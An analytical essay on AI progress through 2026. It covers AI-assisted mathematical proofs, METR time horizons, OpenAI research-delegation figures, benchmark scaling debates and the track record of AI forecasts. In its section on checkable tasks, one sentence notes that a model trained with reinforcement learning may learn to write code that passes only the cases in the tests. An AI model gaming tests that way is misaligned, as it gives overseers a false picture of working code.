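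If mathematicians eventually decide that the proof contains no new concept, that would support sceptics who think AI lacks transformational creativity. It would also mean that the most famous problem in mathematics didn't need a new concept, although many researchers had assumed it would. These sceptics predict that AI will level off because they think hard problems soon require new concepts, and that idea would look considerably weaker in mathematics.

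People also chose the questions. Erdős, Riemann and the mathematicians who studied the Navier–Stokes equations identified these problems as important long before any computer worked on them. The Algorithmic Bridge remarks that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the solver Riemann, because he had to come up with it first. This is a fair point. Nothing in the 2026 record comes close to a machine posing a question that occupies mathematicians for a century, though it would take a century to confirm such a case. The nearest thing is Claude's result in August, which was a by-product of trying to answer Riemann's question and differed from the result Anthropic had asked for. It is still some way from a new question of comparable interest.

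### The problems AI didn't solve

Announcements of this kind leave out the failures, so a list of 722 manuscripts doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran a more systematic test by giving models a fixed budget to attempt 68 open Erdős problems. The best model solved two, or about 3 per cent.

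This result is important evidence that AI still can't prove whatever it is asked to. But people haven't solved these open problems either, so 3 per cent is not obviously a poor score, and it would be useful to know how human specialists would do with the same time and money. The budget also matters. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run reportedly cost millions of dollars for a single problem, and both companies have used unreleased models for some of their best results. The test is therefore probably a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect than to the most AI can do.

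People may also have been closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis than readers of the headlines would have thought. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a proof, about 900 pages long. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, using a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it wasn't ready for publication. If his proof turns out to be correct, a single determined person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed, though taking six weeks instead of almost twelve years would still be a large advantage.

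### Outside mathematics

The other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A chemist or biologist has to do experiments to find out whether an AI system's idea is right, and even a successful experiment doesn't show where the idea came from.

A dispute from September 2026 shows why it is hard to judge what an AI contributed to a discovery. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have received a crucial part of the discovery from its users, even if the enzymes are as real and useful as Anthropic believes. To judge Claude's contribution, an outsider would need to see what the researchers told it and what it added. Without that information, the case is weak evidence that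 AI can make original discoveries in biology.

GPT-5.2's formula in theoretical physics is better documented. Physicists can compare it with the expressions the model started with and check it by calculation. It is evidence of originality in science, but the problem was much more like mathematics than laboratory work.

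## Does progress extend to work that cannot be checked automatically?

Few jobs have an automatic checker like Lean. An editor choosing between two book proposals, or a biologist choosing what to study next, can't run a program to find out which choice is right. So even an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show whether AI is also getting better at tasks that require judgement.

AI should improve fastest at tasks that can be checked automatically, because an automatic check gives reinforcement learning a reward quickly and with little effort. The check also has to be hard to fool, since training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. Code that comes with tests mostly meets these conditions. A computer can test a thousand versions of a short program in minutes, although a model may learn to write code that handles only the cases in the tests. By contrast, it may take two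 years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and in the meantime a confident style might sway a panel that rates proposals.

Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found a speed-up in AI capabilities on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models work without outside tools, a set-up that has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. There was too little older data on that test to be sure, but Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

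A task can have an exact score and still require judgement about what to try next. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had six models try to beat an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimated very roughly that people spend $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, with most of their time going on ideas that fail. The models were cheaper than people only on budgets of up to $3,300 at best. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

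### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is best known for its time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent horizon in three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and a program marks its results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

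METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1. The model then completes half of the eight-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours. These are all human times, and the model itself may finish much faster.

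The horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

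Critics doubt that the horizon means much outside the test. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that it covers only software tasks and that 50 per cent success is far from reliable. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the human times. METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people from its staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also paid bonuses for speed. Witkin adds that automatic marking limits how open-ended a task can be. METR had scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and no model completed more than 30 per cent of the messiest half. That figure is out of date because the models are now old, but Witkin's point about automatic marking still applies.

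METR (2026) accepts many of these limits. It reports that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A machine could easily check whether someone has clicked the right button or filled a cup, so a lack of judgement isn't the only reason AI does badly outside programming and mathematics. The time a task takes a human also doesn't always predict how difficult it is for AI. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them.

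### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its plot in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Estimates of the recent pace range from a doubling every four months (eightfold growth in a year) to one every 3.6 months (tenfold).

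The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, which is understandable. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. But the top of the plot now depends partly on how well people can guess the length of tasks that nobody has been timed doing.

METR also tested judgement directly, using tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. A companion piece, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), repeats this but adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

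These two findings seem to conflict, and Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar was. Both could be true if it was a minimum standard that a design could meet without being worth running. If so, models improved noticeably at designing evaluations within a year but had not yet produced one that METR wanted. It would help to know how often people's designs are useful, since researchers discard many of their own ideas. A fair test would include designs by people, such as newly hired METR staff, without telling the scorers which were which.

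In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging arguments matters because a system that generates many ideas needs a way to pick out the good ones. Newsroom America doesn't give the size of the gap or explain how METR decided which scores were correct. If the correct score was the average of several philosophers' opinions, people had an advantage because their scores were compared with other people's. That is less of a problem if philosophers largely agree about which arguments are bad, as Chakrabarty's literary experts largely agreed about short stories.

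The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them. The distinction also affects how to read other measurements. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this estimate applies only to progress "on the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure".

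### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on the work its own researchers give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete these tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Somebody wanted these tasks done, so the complaint that benchmark tasks are artificial does not apply to them. But nobody fixed the set of tasks in advance. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit the agents, which would inflate the October figures, and may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, which would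 lower them.

Success varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also reports 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

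Communication ranks above code here even though code is easier to check, so checkability alone does not determine success. One likely reason is that people are easier to satisfy with a written summary than with code that has to work inside a huge existing system. The tasks may also differ in length. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that agents have good judgement, but it suggests that work can be easy to test and still hard to do. The 29 per cent for building environments is relevant to METR's result because it suggests that agents can sometimes build a usable evaluation once a person has decided what it should measure.

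OpenAI's researchers say they are still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. An agent's output on a judgement task is therefore less useful than it seems, because someone has to spend time checking it.

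In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning. Researchers may have been unwilling to hand over that work, so the finding doesn't show how well the agents would have planned.

### Is the gap between benchmarks and real work widening?

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks that data of this kind discredits the usual reading of METR's plot. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares 80 per cent horizons, the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes for those at Google. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

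For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of five points goes with roughly one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Extrapolating from this, he gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's, or about nine and six hours. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. (Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.)

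Part of the gap probably comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google based their estimates on such specialists, correcting for the difference could reduce a 33-fold or 41-fold gap to about three- or fourfold. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The longest 80 per cent horizon he cites from METR's measurements is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

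The evidence that the gap is growing depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent. It is possible to fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published figures by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

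This is a crude calculation from two points per month, and the 80 per cent row is especially unreliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than in METR's plot, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed.

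Impossible tasks could produce some of this effect. If 15 per cent of office tasks can't be done as described, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam says that allowing for such problems doesn't change his main conclusions. He may be right, and his figures support Marcus's complaint about reliability. An employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work will care more about its 80 or 99 per cent horizon than its 50 per cent horizon.

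In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who expects very powerful AI soon because of benchmark trends. The chart is a good reason not to infer office performance directly from benchmarks. But it doesn't show a plateau, because agents are still getting better at real tasks. It also doesn't isolate judgement, since the tasks at OpenAI and Google range from debugging to writing summaries.

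### A limit, a lag or a problem of measurement

AI's weaker results on judgement tasks could mean that current methods will never produce good judgement. Judgement may instead be improving much as coding has, only later, or it may just be harder to measure.

*Infinite midwit* takes the most pessimistic view, that developers can't train for what they can't measure. METR found that no design was useful, and OpenAI's researchers think they choose directions better than their agents do, which both fit this view. The improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar fits it less well. It shows that the models of late 2025 weren't at a permanent limit. There could still be one slightly above the level of Opus 5.5, because two readings a year apart on one kind of task can't rule that out.

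If models' judgement is only lagging, it should be able to improve without automatic checks. Developers can pay experts for ratings, and skills that models learn on checkable tasks may carry over. For example, a model that has run thousands of small experiments might get better at guessing which large ones will work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a lag of 20 months at one doubling every four months. That lag would grow by two to three months each year if real tasks took five months per doubling while benchmarks took four. AI would still become able to do a particular job, but later than the benchmarks suggest.

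Such work is also hard to measure. Lee notes that people often disagree about whether a long project went well, and that employers struggle to judge human workers for the same reason. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to establish trends on such tasks. But poor measurement can also make AI look better than it is, because raters can be too generous to a fluent proposal that would fail in practice. And a METR researcher who finds a design useless has learned something about it, even without a formal measurement.

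A longer experiment could separate these explanations. Every six months, METR or a similar organisation could send the newest models and a group of human researchers the same request for research proposals. Experts would rate the proposals without knowing who or what wrote them, and re-rate some old ones to show whether their standards had shifted. The organisation would then fund a random sample, including some with low ratings, and record two years later which had produced anything of value.

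If current methods have a lasting limit, the models' results should level off below those of the human researchers while the models' coding horizons keep growing. If judgement lags, the models should reach each level that people have reached, but later than on checkable tasks. If the problem is measurement, the ratings should fail to predict which proposals succeed, or the experts should disagree so much that their average rating means little. The funded sample matters most for detecting a measurement problem, because it provides evidence of whether an idea worked instead of experts' opinions of it.

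## Has AI fallen short of what was projected?

People have forecast AI progress since the 1950s, and enough of their deadlines have passed to check their accuracy. Some forecasters promised far too much, while others announced that progress was stalling shortly before it sped up.

### Early promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, but anyone who thinks that problem too minor could say the theorem prediction took until 2026.

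Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Governments paid for much of this research and lost patience with it. In 1966 a US committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain cut most of its funding for AI. American funding also shrank in the 1970s, a period researchers call the first AI winter. A second winter followed in the late 1980s, when companies found expert systems too costly to maintain.

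These forecasts were wrong by decades, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence that a lack of creativity is what holds AI back, because much of the work that lost funding had struggled with translation and speech recognition, which computers now do routinely.

More recent forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. Less than eleven months after the deadline, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The forecast was still wrong, because the model was another company's and a person steered it. But someone who had concluded from the miss that such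 a proof was decades away would have been much more wrong.

### Predictions of a wall

Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns from larger models, and argued that it needed to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols. Marcus gave no date or score that would prove him wrong. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, so his suggestion about diminishing returns has held up poorly. The data on 80 per cent time horizons give more support to his complaint that the models were unreliable.

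In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies' next models were improving less than the companies had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the basic stage of training on text, had levelled off. He may have been right about that stage, but overall progress could still speed up through other methods. Companies were already turning to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

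The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived talk that AI progress might hit a wall. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes GPT-5's benchmark gains over its predecessor as marginal and says many fans found it worse to talk to. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November, and by February 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was four times GPT-5's. The article also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He called this unlikely, so later progress doesn't refute him.

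Panels of forecasters have underestimated AI too. In a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13 per cent by mid-2022, but it reached 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

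Forecasters have also overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a survey in which people expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to be 88 per cent at the end of 2025, but it was 81 per cent. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

A single wrong assumption can also make a careful forecast badly wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when AI would transform the economy. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year when the true figure was 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency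 by 3.7 and the second by 243. Her 30 per cent figure came mainly from a study of an image-recognition task that was already fairly easy, so there was less room for improvement.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is probably the best recent case to check because it made dated, numerical predictions. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI agents take over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026 had been impressive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, some of its errors were too cautious. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022.

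*AI 2027*'s writers did not all agree on its dates. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median (the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late) when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The authors graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
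|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The pace varied widely between measures. The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72 per cent instead of the predicted 13, a fifth of the predicted pace, while revenue was ahead of schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75 per cent, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the pace in their central model, but at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

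In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. This is weak evidence that progress was catching up with the scenario, because the group had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also acknowledged some wrong predictions. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, although the scenario said it would, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

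The forecasters changed their dates a great deal over the year. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and had moved superintelligence to 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A system meets that standard when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

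The main reason for the last change was METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, which gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. They say this puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November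 at less than 4 per cent.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, even though a company about to sell shares has reason to exaggerate its progress. Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

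The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with one jump at Claude Mythos. Between August and November, then, the *AI 2027* team's assessment of AI progress moved from behind schedule to ahead of it mostly because of new evidence, and only slightly because AI had improved in those three months.

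### What the Epoch Capabilities Index combines

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI created the index because no single benchmark covers the whole range of models. Old models score close to zero on hard tests, and new ones score close to 100 per cent on easy tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula that puts them on one scale:

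score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = *σ*(*α*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *α*_b is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

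The index's units are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the current version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the current version. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year, or three quarters of the gap between those two models.

Epoch AI tested whether growth had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the months that followed. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so the data support a speed-up after 2024 but not an exact growth rate. They also don't show whether the speed-up was a single change or the start of continuing acceleration.

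### A scale without equal units

Lewis objects that none of these measures has equal units. On the Celsius scale, each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. But someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. The scores probably put the two people in the right order, but they don't show how much better one is than the other.

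The choice of scale can decide whether progress looks exponential. Suppose that a model's 50 per cent time horizon grows fourfold every year, and that its success rate follows the simplest version of METR's curve. The table describes the same imaginary progress in three ways:

| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since year 1 | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 hours | 2 | 50% |
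| 3 | 32 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 128 hours | 6 | 94% |
| 5 | 512 hours | 8 | 98% |

Progress explodes when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and levels off when measured by success on eight-hour tasks. Lewis makes a similar point about real models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the exponential growth may come from how human working time rises with difficulty. A schoolchild might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour, but few people would conclude that the doctoral student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

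The ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at both ends fits the scores about equally well. He thinks this matters less than the way benchmarks change as models do. From 2024, researchers introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to train models for such work. These tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. METR's task suite may have a similar problem, because the growth it measures sped up roughly when models finished the very short tasks and moved on to longer ones. The apparent acceleration in 2024 might therefore come partly from a flaw that the measures share.

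Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since newer tests could separate models more sharply without distorting the index. His explanation fits the lack of any speed-up on WeirdML V2, which separates models less sharply, but Epoch AI's suggestion about the focus of recent training fits it too.

Lewis's objection also applies to sceptics who say progress is slowing. A total halt is easier to detect than a slowdown, because if new models could do nothing that last year's models couldn't, progress would be zero whether measured in hours, doublings or index points. Progress has not halted so far in 2026, since models have completed longer tasks and helped to prove theorems that earlier models could not. It is much less certain whether AI is now improving twice as fast as it was, because judging that requires comparing the sizes of two improvements.

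### More code, more software and more money

Lewis thinks economic figures may be the least bad summary, because everyone understands what it would mean for unemployment to double. But they mostly measure usefulness and adoption, and can fall short of projections while capability grows.

Software is the clearest example. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade someone to use the result. The gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that infer economic growth from the amount of code AI writes, but it is not evidence that the models have stopped improving.

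Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. In METR's trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers slower. AI Futures Project cites a later METR study that found developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, although METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would have been without AI. METR considered those answers very weak evidence. In a 2026 survey, METR asked separately about working faster and producing more value, and warned that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Someone who uses AI to finish an unneeded report in half the time is working faster without producing more value.

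The price of a completed task is another measure of efficiency. If an agent fails, someone has to notice and run it again, so the average cost is

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

If an attempt costs $5, a person's check costs $20 and the agent succeeds half the time, each completed task costs $50. Halving the price of the attempt saves only $5 per completed task, while raising the success rate to 80 per cent lowers the cost to about $31. Cheaper computing therefore helps less than greater reliability when people have to check the work. METR's "expenditure horizon", the point at which agents become more expensive than people, measures what agents can do economically on their own. According to The Decoder, it shows very little about how much they speed up human researchers. To measure that, METR would need to compare the same researchers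 working with and without AI.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than many forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined rate can rise like this even if no company's growth speeds up. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

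AI revenue can grow without raising profits for the companies that sell AI or those that buy it. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that the share of firms seeing any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent, even though more large firms were using agents widely. Landymore cites an investor at Sequoia Capital who believes that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could justify the investments companies are proposing. If he is right, AI could keep improving and still fall badly short of investors' expectations.

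### Current forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they refer to different milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman has said the company might totally fail to reach this goal.

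The forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed experts in April and May, give later dates for AI in general:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
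| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Automating AI research is a narrower task than matching professionals in every desk job, so someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second much later. The term "AGI" is too vague to identify which milestone people mean. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, told the Guardian, according to HotNews.ro, that the term made more sense when AI systems could only play games such as chess and Go. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, whereas a forecaster who expects regulation or a pause should choose a later date for the same milestone. The Metaculus and institute figures also predate METR's report.

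Some of the disagreement is real. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written well before METR's report, gave this about a 6 per cent chance. Lifland and colleagues get mid-2028 by extending the trend in self-reported productivity gains, but the second half of 2027 from a simple projection of "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Research taste is a form of judgement, so if AI's judgement improves more slowly than its performance on checkable tasks, the earlier date is too optimistic.

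*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's forecast, says that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's finding makes that look doubtful if "self-improving" includes AI that speeds up human researchers. The prediction could still be right if the term means AI that designs its successor without humans, because Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work.

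## What could slow or stop the growth of AI capability?

AI could stop improving for reasons unrelated to creativity. Developers might run short of training text, chips, electricity or money, or companies and governments might decide to hold AI back. How soon the shortages would matter depends largely on how much extra computing power each improvement takes.

### What a scaling law predicts

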